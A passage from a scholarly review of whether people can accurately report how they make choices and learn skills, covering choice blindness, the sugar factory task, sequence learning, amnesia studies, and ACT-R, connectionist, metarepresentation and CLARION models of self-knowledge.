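Ericsson and Simon nevertheless accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's results. The private facts that Nisbett and Wilson say people can know are nearly the same as the contents that Ericsson and Simon place in short-term memory. Both pairs would expect a shopper to be unable to report that an item's position on the table had influenced her. They disagree about whether such failures are a reason to distrust what people say about steps they did attend to.

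### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues introduced a method for studying explanations that cannot be true. Participants choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then shows them their choice and asks them to justify it. On some trials, the experimenter secretly shows them the face they rejected. People often don't notice, and explain why they prefer it. This is called choice blindness. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) notes that other experimenters have extended it to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

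Suppose a participant chooses an unsmiling face, sees a smiling one in its place and says "I liked her smile". He cannot have chosen the first face for its smile, so his explanation must come from the picture in front of him or from general ideas about what makes a face attractive. This shows that he can give a reason without any access to the process that led to his choice.

The implications for explanations given when nobody has swapped the pictures are less clear. The trick gives people false information about what they chose, and they could construct a reason from it even if they would otherwise have remembered the real one. The 2021 study also links confident confabulation to decisions with only weak internal support. Someone who barely preferred one face to the other may have had little in mind to report or to contradict the experimenter with. Someone with a strong reason for their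 choice, such as rejecting a flat because it had no lift for their wheelchair, would presumably be much harder to fool.

### Choosing homes and films

The strongest recent evidence that people can know how they made a choice comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes to decide. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

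In the classical theory of such choices, a person gives each option a value

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\, x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the option's score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the person gives that attribute, and then chooses the option with the higher value. But people also use shortcuts, such as considering only the attribute they care about most. To take an invented example with three attributes, suppose someone gives weights of 0.8 to size, 0.4 to the kitchen and −0.6 to traffic. One home scores 5, 2 and 4 on these attributes, and another scores 4, 5 and 2. Their values are 2.4 and 4.0, so the classical method selects the second home. Someone who looks only at size will choose the first. Over 100 choices, such differences allow a statistical model to estimate both the weights and the method.

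Only 40% of the participants used the classical method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they could have marked people's reports as wrong when the error was in their own model of how people chose.

The reported weights were close to those that the models estimated:

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | Excluding people who used only one attribute |
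|---|---|---|
| Homes, with the same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, with different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, and most of them could say which one. The last column shows that these participants did not account for most of the accuracy. The results also changed little when Morris and colleagues left out attributes that participants said they had given almost no weight.

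Participants' reports of their method of choosing were less accurate than their reports of the weights. Those who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not, but the standardized relationship between reports and estimates was only 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. Some of this gap may arise because a person's method is hard to estimate from their choices. The gap is also roughly what one would expect if people remember which attributes they paid attention to better than how they combined them.

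Morris and colleagues also showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out that participant's weights and method accurately. The participants described how they had chosen better than these observers did, which is evidence of awareness by the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The participants were also more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

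Outdoing an observer is not yet evidence of access to the process itself, because a person can do so by knowing their own tastes or remembering what they attended to, as Nisbett and Wilson pointed out in 1977. Someone who has hated traffic noise for years could report a large negative weight for traffic without remembering any of the 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a way to check this when they discussed clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose reports of how they weigh information are partly accurate but may just repeat what they learned in training. Researchers could ask people for their weights before they make any choices. If these earlier reports were as accurate as the later ones, the later ones would provide no extra information about what happened during the choices. Researchers have since given language models a similar task, training them to use new weights so that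 they could not simply rely on familiar preferences.

### Why the renters succeeded and the shoppers failed

A person choosing a home has to consider size and traffic, and probably has thoughts such as "too noisy", which Ericsson and Simon expect people to remember and report. A shopper comparing stockings has to look at each pair but has no reason to think about where it lies. The renters also had an easier question to answer. Morris and colleagues gave them a list of attributes and asked how much each had mattered over many similar choices, whereas the shoppers had to come up with the cause of a single choice themselves.

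But a better question alone would not have helped the shoppers, who still denied the influence of position when the interviewers suggested it. Noticing a possible cause, as the film viewers did with the noise of the power saw, also helps little if people then have to guess whether it made a difference. People do best when they were influenced by something they thought about while deciding, because they can then answer the question by remembering the thought.

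A person's explanation could be accurate about some influences on her choices and miss others. Suppose renters also have a slight tendency to choose whichever home appears on the right of the screen. A renter who says "I mostly cared about size, and a little about traffic" could match her estimated weights almost perfectly without knowing about this tendency. Missing it would not lower her score, because position was not among the nine attributes she rated.

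## Experiments on skills that people perform better than they can describe

People choosing a home can usually remember thinking about its size or the traffic, but someone learning to steer a boat may get better over many attempts without having any thought that explains the improvement. To study skills like steering, psychologists have people practise a task, measure how well they do it, and separately test what they can say about it.

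### Running a sugar factory

In one much-used task, participants manage a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they hire between 100 and 1,200 workers, and a computer shows how much sugar the factory has produced, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. Their goal is an output of 9,000 tons. If $W_t$ is the workforce in hundreds and $P_t$ is the output in thousands of tons, then

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

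where $\varepsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an output of 6,000 tons, 700 workers will produce about 8,000 (2 × 7 − 6 = 8). After an output of 9,000 tons, the same 700 workers will produce only about 5,000. Participants don't know the equation, and it is hard to guess because the same choice has different results at different times.

In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) compared how well people controlled such systems with how well they answered a written questionnaire about them. A typical question gave the current output and the next workforce and asked for the next output. Practice improved only people's control, while verbal instruction improved only their answers. Thinking aloud alone affected neither, as Ericsson and Simon would expect, but people who received the instruction and also thought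 aloud controlled the system better.

ACT* could explain this last result, although the experiments didn't test that explanation. People who talk through each decision may keep the instruction in working memory, where it can guide their choices, while people who work in silence may remember it only when they reach the questionnaire.

People who controlled the system well tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Nine of the ten correlations between the two scores were negative, with an average of −0.31, though only one was statistically significant by itself. Broadbent and a colleague later proposed that people have two ways of learning, a selective one that they can report and a passive one that accumulates information about which events occur together.

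### Telling a partner what to do

Stanley and colleagues (1989) let learners decide what to say, which avoided the problem that a questionnaire could ask about things they had never considered. Participants practised the sugar factory task or an equivalent one with a simulated person, and at intervals explained to an unseen partner how to do it. Their own control improved well before their instructions could bring a partner to the same level, although the instructions became more useful with long practice.

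A partner's score measures whether an instruction is useful, not whether the learner followed it. One piece of advice for dealing with the simulated person was to be polite if you want the other person to be polite. A learner could have given that advice before the first trial. Stanley and colleagues thought that people find such everyday models easier to put into words than memories of particular trials. If so, learners may pass on the everyday model even when they rely mostly on the memories to do the task.

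An accurate instruction can also fail to help. "I do whatever worked last time the output was 6,000" might describe a learner's method exactly, but the partner didn't see what worked last time. A simple rule supplied by the experimenters did improve people's control, so the task can be taught at least partly in words.

### Whether the questions reach the relevant knowledge

Shanks and St John (1994) set two conditions for concluding that people can't report what they have learned. The questions must be about the knowledge that improved performance, and they must be sensitive enough to detect it. Newell and Shanks (2014) applied similar standards to decision-making, adding that experimenters should ask promptly and use reliable measures. They found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect people's decisions.

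Berry herself helped to show that the sugar factory questionnaire might fail the first condition. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) pointed out that people who keep missing the target see more of the system than people who keep hitting it, who meet the same few situations again and again. Because the questions sample the whole system, poor controllers could have come across more of the answers.

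In their first experiment, 38 students completed two blocks of 30 trials. In the second block, students who met a wider variety of situations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students answered 56% of questions correctly when they had met the situation before and 39% when they had not. The correlation between being on target and answering correctly was only −0.10, which is compatible with no relationship. It reached −0.73 in a subgroup of 28 students, but a statistical model had selected that subgroup using the same two scores, which probably exaggerated the correlation.

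A second experiment partly contradicted the explanation. Students who had a new target in each block encountered more situations than those with a constant target (39.5 versus 31.1), yet they answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 versus 9.7 out of 24). Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students had encountered too many situations to remember them.

How much had the students in the first experiment learned? Someone who knew the equation would choose

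$$W_t = \frac{9 + P_{t-1}}{2}$$

or the nearest whole number. Outputs of 8,000 and 10,000 tons also counted as on target, so this person would succeed on about five trials in six, or 25 out of 30. The students averaged 7.6 in the first block and about 9 in the second, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Random choices would succeed about four times in 30, so the students had learned something, but much less than the word "skill" suggests.

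Five of the students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. Buchner and colleagues simulated a manager who always hires 900 workers and never looks at the output. This manager was on target 10.3 times out of 30 on average, which is slightly better than the students. With 900 workers, the equation becomes

$$P_t - 9 = -(P_{t-1} - 9) + \varepsilon$$

A factory whose output starts 3,000 tons below the target therefore alternates between 3,000 tons above it and 3,000 tons below it until the random changes bring it closer. Scores on individual runs ranged from 0 to 29.

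A student who says "I kept it around 900" could be describing their method completely and accurately, but would still do badly on the questionnaire because its questions are about changes in output that the method doesn't take into account.

This objection doesn't explain why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control, and Buchner and colleagues say their results don't bear on several other dissociations found with such tasks. But it does suggest that the gap between skill and reportable knowledge is not a fixed property of the task. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments to find out when the two go together and when they don't. Buchner and colleagues expect them to go together in people with enough experience to work out a rule like the equation, and also in people who have learned almost nothing.

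### Key presses in a repeating order

Willingham, Nissen and Bullemer (1989) gave participants a task with nothing to figure out. A mark appeared in one of four positions on a screen, and participants pressed the key below it as fast as they could. The positions followed a repeating ten-step sequence. Participants, including a subgroup who said afterwards that they had noticed no sequence, sped up more than practice with the keys alone could explain. When asked to predict each position before it appeared, this subgroup performed essentially at chance and learned the sequence no faster than people who had never seen it.

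The prediction task tests the right knowledge, since knowing the next position would speed up a key press, but it isn't very sensitive. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone's knowledge of the sequence lets them predict 40% of the positions, when guessing would give a third. On a test of 50 predictions they would get about 20 right, compared with 17 for a guesser. Only about a quarter of such people would score reliably above chance. The key-press data include many more responses per person, so they could reveal knowledge that the prediction test missed.

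Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) found this pattern in a related field, where people search faster through displays they have seen before. Almost four in five tests of whether people recognised the repeated displays gave non-significant results, but together the tests showed recognition slightly better than chance. Shanks (2017) also warned against selecting "unaware" participants after the fact. An interview is an imperfect measure, so some people who mention no sequence will have noticed one, and a second test will tend to show that they know more than they said.

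Perruchet and Amorim (1992) argued that knowledge of short fragments of the sequence could explain the faster key presses. A participant may know that the far right often follows the far left without realising that the whole sequence repeats. If the interviewer asks only about a repeating sequence, that participant can correctly answer "I didn't notice one", even though they could have reported the fragment.

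Defenders of unconscious learning can reply to the demand for more sensitive tests, with good reason, that a prediction test may itself measure unconscious knowledge. Pressing the correct key raises a participant's score even if they would describe the response as a guess. Dienes and Berry (1997), who reviewed many such studies, argued that knowledge can count as implicit when people choose correctly but believe they are guessing. By this standard, people may know the next position without knowing that they know it. In Lindsey's terms, they have no representation of the state as a state.

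Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2001) tested whether people could control their knowledge of a sequence they had practised. After training, they asked people to produce a sequence that avoided the old one. People who had trained without a pause between a key press and the next mark still produced pieces of the old sequence, as if they couldn't tell what to avoid. But participants did avoid it when Wilkinson and Shanks (2004) repeated the experiment, which weakens the best evidence that people can't deliberately control what they know about a sequence.

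### Learning by people with amnesia

People with amnesia provide a different kind of evidence because brain damage, rather than the wording of a question, limits what they can report. Nissen and Bullemer (1987) found that patients with severe memory loss got faster at responding to a repeating sequence of positions without noticing that it repeated. In Squire and Frambach (1990), patients learned to control the sugar factory as well as healthy participants did in the first session, but knew less about the task when questioned. In a later session, the healthy participants controlled the factory better than the patients.

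The objection about relevance applies here too. Simple adjustments that require hardly any memory of earlier trials, such as hiring a few more workers when output is low, may be enough for an ordinary score in the first session. The healthy participants may have moved ahead later because they could remember what had happened before, which would mean that reportable knowledge is useful for the skill.

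Patients with damaged memory may also know something during the task but forget it before the interview. Kinder and Shanks (2001) showed that dissociations in amnesia need not come from two separate kinds of memory. When they lowered the learning rate of a single network, it became much worse at recognising particular items but hardly worse at judging whether new items followed the same pattern. Recognition required the network to have learned the details of each item, whereas the judgement required only what many items had in common. The simulation doesn't establish that a single system produces the patients' results.

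### A shortcut that children used before they mentioned it

Siegler and Stern (1998) gave second graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add 24 and then subtract it, or notice that the 24s cancel out and answer 18 at once. After each problem, the experimenters asked how the child had solved it. They judged that a child had used the shortcut if the child answered within about four seconds and showed no visible sign of calculating.

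Nearly nine in ten of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. For a few problems, they answered almost immediately but still said they had added and subtracted the numbers. Most then began to describe the shortcut within a handful of problems.

These reports meet several of the sceptics' requirements. The experimenters asked immediately, about a single problem, and the shortcut is easy to describe. A child who said "I added and then took it away" was giving an answer that had been true a few minutes earlier, and seems to have been repeating a memorised description of a process the child no longer used.

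But some children may have known they were using the shortcut and kept quiet. Skipping the calculation can feel like cheating, especially to a child whose teacher expects to see the working. They might have mentioned it only after several correct answers had convinced them it was allowed. Solution times cannot exclude this explanation, because a child who hides a shortcut answers as quickly as one who hasn't noticed using it. An experimenter could test it by telling some children beforehand that shortcuts are welcome. If those children still reported calculating on their first fast answers, reluctance would be a much less likely explanation.

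Within minutes, the children could describe what they were doing, whereas many people who manage the sugar factory never arrive at a usable description of what they do.

### Retrieving earlier trials

*Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based* (Taatgen and Wallach, 2002) explains the sugar factory results with an ACT-R model that never learns a rule for the factory. The model begins with simple adjustments, such as hiring up to 200 more workers when output is too low. Such adjustments account for 86% of participants' first ten choices. The model stores each trial as a fact, for example that output rose from 3,000 to 12,000 tons with 800 workers. As these facts accumulate, it increasingly looks for an earlier trial that resembles the current one and repeats the choice it made then.

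The match need not be exact. Suppose the output is 2,000 tons, the target is 9,000, and the model remembers a trial on which 500 workers raised output from 1,000 to 8,000. It calculates how similar two numbers are by dividing the smaller by the larger, which gives 1/2 for the starting outputs and 8/9 for the results. The total mismatch is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{9}\right) \approx 0.61$$

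and the model lowers the memory's activation in proportion. If no other memory is more active, the model hires 500 workers, which will produce about 8,000 tons.

To test the model, Taatgen and Wallach had 20 people control the factory for 40 trials while another 20 each watched a record of one of these people's trials. All 40 people then controlled it themselves. Those who had practiced were on target 10.2 times out of 40 on average, and those who had only watched 9.5 times, compared with about 5 for random choices. When the researchers gave the model each participant's first 40 trials as memories, its scores were similar. Participants also correctly answered about 31% of questions on situations they had met and about 21% of questions on new ones, and the model reproduced this result.

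A rival model by Dienes and Fahey (1995) also retrieves past trials but stores only the successful ones. Lebiere and colleagues found that it fitted the data about as well as their ACT-R model, but they preferred their own because participants did not know exactly which outputs the experimenters counted as successes.

In the ACT-R model, the knowledge behind the skill consists of facts, the kind of knowledge that ACT-R makes available for report. People fail to state the rule because they never learned one, and they may fail the questionnaire because it asks about situations they haven't met. But a person who had just hired 500 workers might be able to say "I remember something like this working before", which would describe the process well.

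### Learning to expect the next position

Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) explained sequence learning with a network that contains neither rules nor stored trials. In their experiment, each mark appeared in one of six positions. Some positions were chosen at random, and the rest followed a complicated set of probabilities. Over about 60,000 trials, participants became faster at responding to marks in positions that were likely given the previous ones, and their responses came to depend on up to three earlier positions.

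The network tries to predict the next position. It receives the current position together with a copy of its own hidden activity from the previous step:

$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = g(Vh_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current position, $h_t$ is the activity of the hidden units, and $y_t$ contains the network's predictions for the next position. $W$, $U$ and $V$ are sets of weights, and the functions $f$ and $g$ keep the activity within limits. After each step, training changes the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error.

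The copied activity matters because the same position can have different successors. In a sequence that repeats 1, 2, 3, 2, a 3 follows the first 2, and a 1 follows the second. The current position is 2 in both cases, but the hidden activity differs because it carries a trace of the earlier positions, so the network can learn to predict 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Cleeremans and McClelland assumed that people respond faster to positions they expect more strongly, and the network reproduced the main patterns in their participants' response times.

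The network stores its knowledge in its weights, which explains why people might be unable to describe the sequence. It less easily explains why Willingham's participants could not predict the next position, because the network's expectations are patterns of activity, and a person who could choose the strongest one would predict above chance. A modeller must add that these expectations are too weak to use deliberately, or that they guide hand movements but are unavailable to the process that produces a considered guess.

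Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, argues that networks explain unconscious knowledge better than symbolic theories do. In a symbolic system, he says, a rule must be accessed before it can act, which leaves no principled difference between conscious and unconscious knowledge. This argument seems to confuse access for use with access for report, since a production rule in ACT* or ACT-R can act without being reportable.

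Cleeremans has a stronger argument against the idea that all hidden knowledge comes from knowledge compilation. He cites Pacton and colleagues' (2001) research on spelling as evidence that people become sensitive to regularities that nobody made explicit. This evidence doesn't count against models that retrieve past cases, because a child could judge a new spelling by its resemblance to remembered words.

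### Results that would tell the models apart

Success in one task doesn't decide between the two kinds of model, because researchers have applied each to the other's home ground. Gibson, Fichman and Plaut (1997) built a network that learns to control the sugar factory, and Lebiere and Wallach modelled sequence learning in ACT-R. CLARION, an architecture that combines a network with explicit rules, has also simulated the factory. Better performance in familiar situations doesn't separate them either, since a network also does best on inputs like those it was trained on. They do make different predictions about three other tests:

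| Test | If people retrieve past trials | If the knowledge is in connection weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same trial in another direction | They do about as well as in the practised direction | They do worse unless they also learned that direction |
| Give them one surprising trial | It can determine their next choice in a similar situation | It changes that choice only slightly |
| Ask immediately which earlier trial they relied on | They can often name it | They have no stored trial to name and must reconstruct one |

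Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe evidence that people use stored examples in some tasks. People who had practised a few problems such as D + 3 = G by counting forward through the alphabet were also quick to answer G − 3, as they would be if they remembered the whole example. In new experiments with Anderson and Fincham's sports schedules, people again did better in the practised direction, which suggests that they used rules, but they also did better on repeated examples.

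The existing sugar factory task could be used to test this. In the task, a manager is given the current output and a target, and chooses a workforce. Berry and Broadbent's questions gave the output and the workforce and asked for the next output, while Taatgen and Wallach's gave two outputs and asked for the workforce. An experimenter could ask the same participants both kinds of question about the same trials. If they could answer only in the direction they had practised, a store of past trials would be a poor explanation. Equal scores would be less decisive, because a network that had also learned to predict outputs could answer both kinds.

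The single surprising trial is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Taatgen notes that networks in the PDP tradition learn gradually, but a modeller can raise the learning rate, and some theories combine a slow network with a fast one for recent events. In ACT-R, a trial that occurred only once may not be active enough to retrieve.

The third test is the most relevant to self-reports. Anderson and colleagues asked 15 of their participants after every question whether they had used an example or a rule. Another 13 rated their own speed instead, so the researchers could check whether asking about strategy changed how people worked. The same design would suit the sugar factory, where participants would also name the output and workforce they had in mind. An experimenter could then see whether the trials participants named predicted their choices better than other, equally similar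 trials.

Dienes and Fahey (1998) asked participants whether they recognised situations from earlier in the task. People responded about equally well to old situations whether they recognised them or not. If they had been retrieving past trials as ordinary facts, they should have made better choices in the situations they recognised. The result therefore favours knowledge that works without recollection. However, three-digit workforce figures look much alike, so a person could draw on an earlier trial without being confident enough to say that they had seen it before.

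## Simulated systems that represent their own states

Siegler and Stern's second graders used a shortcut a few problems before they could describe it. In between, something made the shortcut available to the process that produces speech. Neither the production rules of ACT* nor the weights of an ordinary network would do this alone, so some modellers have added a part that represents what the rest of the system is doing.

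In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued for a part that represents the system's own states. They called ordinary networks first-order networks, whose knowledge of rules stays implicit "unless an external theorist intervenes" (quoted in McClelland and Cleeremans).

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on facts about an English family and an Italian one, such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto". Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. Yet some of the hidden units, which lie between input and output, came to respond to nationality. Hinton could discover this by examining the units, but the network could use the information only to complete sentences about the two families. Cleeremans concludes that the network was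 sensitive to nationality without being aware of it.

### From skill to description in children

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children re-encode the knowledge built into a skill in new forms that other mental processes can use. She called this representational redescription.

McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, retells Karmiloff-Smith's example of the French phrase "un mouchoir", which can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". In the first phase, a child uses the phrase correctly. In the second, the child may say "un de mouchoir" to mean exactly one, a distinction that French does not mark. In the third, the child drops the extra word and sounds the same as in the first. But Karmiloff-Smith held that the child now produces the phrase from a different representation, which the child may be able to become conscious of and use in planning what to say. Anyone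 who recorded only whether the phrase was correct would miss the difference between the first phase and the third.

She also held that success, not failure, triggers this process. Development would then run in the opposite direction to learning in ACT*, where beginners start with facts they can state and end with rules they can't. Both accounts could be right about different skills. The children in Siegler and Stern's study fit her order, although giving a few fast answers hardly amounts to mastering a skill.

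Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubted that children need new representations. She imagined a girl, Paloma, who has drawn people so often that she does it as a single routine. When an experimenter asks for "a man that does not exist", Paloma leaves out a leg. Karmiloff-Smith would say that Paloma has redescribed the routine as a set of parts. Abrahamsen suggested that Paloma may simply have learned to use her existing concept of a leg to find the right place in the routine.

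The two accounts explain what Paloma says about her drawing differently. If she has redescribed the routine, "I do the head first, then the body" could come from the routine itself. On Abrahamsen's account, it could come from what she knows about bodies, and she might get the order wrong. Abrahamsen didn't claim to have settled the matter and wanted modellers to build both versions and compare them with data.

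Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, suspected that redescription depends on learning a language, whereas Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that language was more likely to depend on redescription. In his story, a child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and repeats it near the stove without much idea of what it means. Repeating such half-understood comments gives the child labels, which later become objects of thought. Dennett called this sketch crude and offered no data. If he is right, children first describe their own activity in words copied from others, and these descriptions become grounded only as the children connect the words with what they are doing.

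There was also no working mechanism. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested copying a trained network and removing the least useful units from the copy. The smaller copy would be easier to manipulate, while the original went on performing the skill. Abrahamsen thought this was their most promising idea, but she noted that a pruned network fits the original examples less well. A report based on the copy could therefore be wrong about the original network.

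### A network that bets on another network's answers

*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) presents working models in which a second-order network takes the internal activity of another network as its input. In the first simulation, a first-order network with 20 input units, five hidden units and ten output units learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9. The second-order network received the activity of the five hidden units and had to reproduce the activity of all 35 first-order units.

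After 50 to 100 rounds of training, the second-order network had reduced its error by a larger proportion than the first-order network. This shows that the hidden activity contained usable information before the first-order network could name the digits well. The comparison slightly overstates the second-order network's advantage, because five of the 35 values it had to produce were the same five it received as input.

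In the second simulation, the first-order network again learned to recognise digits, this time from the seven segments of a digital display. The second-order network received the activity of the first-order network's 100 hidden units and learned to bet high when that network's answer was correct and low when it was wrong.

The bets were good at first, fell to chance around the fortieth round, and then improved again. At the low point, the first-order network was getting half the digits right, while random answers would have got 10% right. Cleeremans compares this to a person who answers well above chance but claims to be guessing.

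A much simpler system would produce a similar curve, however. Suppose the first-order network is right on a proportion $p$ of trials, and a bettor ignores its activity and always places whichever bet has been winning more often. The bettor will be right on a proportion

$$\max(p,\, 1-p)$$

of the trials. This is 90% when $p$ is 0.1, 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 100% when $p$ is 1. Cleeremans and colleagues did find that their second-order networks mostly bet low early in training and high later on. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that the bets depended on the state of the first-order network on each trial. For that, one would need to know whether the second-order network bet high on some digits and low on others during the same round, and was right to do so.

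### What the bets reveal

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) used a different design to simulate experiments in which people bet on their own answers. One participant was GY, a patient who can locate objects in a part of his visual field where he is not aware of seeing them. Others had memorised strings of letters such as "TSXVPP" and then judged whether new strings followed the same hidden grammar.

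In these simulations, the first-order network learned to reproduce its input. Comparator units computed the difference between each input unit and the corresponding output unit, and the second-order network used these differences to bet. For the grammar task, Pasquali and colleagues first trained the second-order network to bet on random patterns, half of which the first-order network had learned. They then reset the first-order network, froze the second-order network's weights and moved on to the letter strings. This kept the second-order network from memorising which strings to bet high on.

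They counted a bet as advantageous if it was high after a correct answer or low after a wrong one. With faint stimuli, the networks located 78.5% of the objects correctly but placed advantageous bets on only 48.5% of the trials, which Pasquali and colleagues treat as chance. This measure punishes caution, since a network that is usually right will score badly if it usually bets low. Their figures also make it possible to calculate how often people and networks bet high after correct and incorrect answers:

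| Condition | People: high bets when correct | People: high bets when wrong | Networks: high bets when correct | Networks: high bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 16% | 23% | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Grammar, not told the rules | 45% | 33% | 51% | 30% |
| Grammar, told the rules | 73% | 27% | 65% | 25% |

With faint stimuli, GY's bets carried almost no information about whether he was right. The networks bet cautiously, but their bets were informative, since they bet high four times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. The simulation fits the grammar task better. The last figure in the table is less reliable than the others because the networks simulating people who knew the rules made mistakes on only 2% of trials.

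Even a perfect bettor would reveal only how reliable an answer was. The woman who adds 4 and 3 could bet heavily on 7 whether she had counted or remembered it. In the comparator design, the comparator units receive nothing from the hidden layer, so two first-order networks that reached the same output in different ways would lead to the same bet. Anyone who could see the input and output units could also work out the bet, so betting would be a weak case of privileged self-access.

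A third simulation did give the second-order network the hidden activity. The task was a card game in which people choose from four decks and bet on each card before turning it over. When the second-order network learned slowly, its bets improved later than the first-order network's choice of decks, as people's bets often do. When it learned faster, the two improved together. But at either speed, it learned only to predict wins and losses. Pasquali and colleagues also note that players see after each card whether their bet was good, so a person could learn to bet well without being aware of what they knew about the decks.

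A design by Andrew Lampinen and McClelland (2020) comes closer to representing a method. In their system, one network translates an activation pattern into the connection weights of another network, which performs a task. Because the pattern consists of activations, other networks can operate on it. Lampinen trained one to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and it could then do the same for games it had not practised converting.

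The pattern matches the weights because it produced them. If further practice changed the weights directly, the pattern would be out of date. McClelland also says the system falls short of Karmiloff-Smith's idea because Lampinen did the constructive part himself, whereas a child does it unaided.

### Rules extracted from a skill

Ron Sun's cognitive architecture CLARION constructs its own explicit rules from a skill it has learned. A network on the lower level learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. The upper level contains explicit rules, which Sun takes to be the knowledge people can put into words. *From Implicit Skills to Explicit Knowledge* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 2001) uses CLARION to model how people learn to steer a simulated vessel through a minefield using sonar and other instruments.

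Suppose the sonar shows a mine straight ahead and clear water to the left, the fuel tank is half full, and the network turns left. CLARION extracts a rule from this action if

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b) - Q(x,a) > \theta$$

Here $Q(x,a)$ is the network's estimate of the value of action $a$ in situation $x$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $y$ is the situation that follows, and $b$ ranges over the actions available there. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the threshold $\theta$ sets how much better than the network expected the action must turn out. As an invented example, suppose $r$ is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the estimate for turning left is 0.4 and the best estimate in the next situation is 0.8. The left side is then 0.32, and if the threshold is 0.1, CLARION adds the rule "If there is a mine ahead, the left is clear and the tank is half full, turn left."

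CLARION then keeps count of how often the rule succeeds and tries out broader and narrower conditions. Suppose turning left has worked on three of the four occasions that fit the original rule, and on nine of ten if the fuel level is ignored. CLARION compares the two conditions by calculating

$$\log_2 \frac{9+1}{10+2} - \log_2 \frac{3+1}{4+2} \approx 0.32$$

where the added ones and twos reduce the influence of small samples. The result is positive, so the broader condition is better. CLARION widens conditions one value at a time, but after several such steps the fuel level may drop out, leaving "If there is a mine ahead and the left is clear, turn left."

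CLARION built the rule from the situation, the network's choice, its value estimates and the results, without examining the network's weights. The rule therefore summarises when an action works, not how the network came to choose it. The network may have turned left because of a combination of sonar readings and fuel level that isn't in the rule. A modeller could test this by switching off the rules and presenting a mine ahead, clear water to the left and an almost empty tank. If the network went straight on, the rule would be wrong about the network, even if turning left was still the best action.

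A rule in CLARION that begins as a description of the network's behaviour can also cause later turns, because the system combines the outputs of its rule and network levels when it chooses an action. "I turned left because there was a mine ahead" could therefore be a true account of one turn but a reconstruction of the next, if the network would have made that turn anyway. To tell the two apart, the system would need a record of how much each level contributed to each turn, not just a list of its rules.

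### Reflection in ACT-R and the Common Model

Symbolic architectures can gain access to their own procedures more directly, because they can store the steps as facts. John Anderson and Jon Fincham (2014), in *Extending Problem-Solving Procedures Through Reflection*, taught 75 children and adults a new kind of arithmetic problem. In "4\$3", the first number is the start of a sum and the second is the number of terms, each smaller than the last, so the answer is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Participants then faced problems that the procedure didn't cover, such as "4\$X = 9", where the number of terms is unknown. To solve this, they had to notice that the old procedure stops after a set number of terms, and change it to stop when the total reaches 9.

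Anderson and Fincham added a metacognitive module to ACT-R to explain how people examine and change their own procedures. The module can hold the steps of a procedure as declarative knowledge, modify them, create new ones and rehearse them. Brain scans suggested that participants went through four stages (encoding, planning, solving and responding), and the model accounted for differences in how long these stages lasted across 128 problems. Anderson and Fincham linked the module to the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

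This is good evidence that people think about their procedures when a familiar one fails, but it doesn't establish that they would describe those procedures correctly. The module works on declarative steps, and production rules remain as hidden as before. After knowledge compilation, a participant could still reflect on, change and clearly explain the steps while a compiled rule produced the answers to ordinary problems.

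The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to describe what architectures such as ACT-R and Soar have in common, including a working memory and separate long-term memories for facts and procedures. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), John Laird and colleagues suggest that a system can reason about its own thinking largely with the mechanisms it already uses to reason about the world, if its working memory contains explicit representations of its cognitive abilities and processes.

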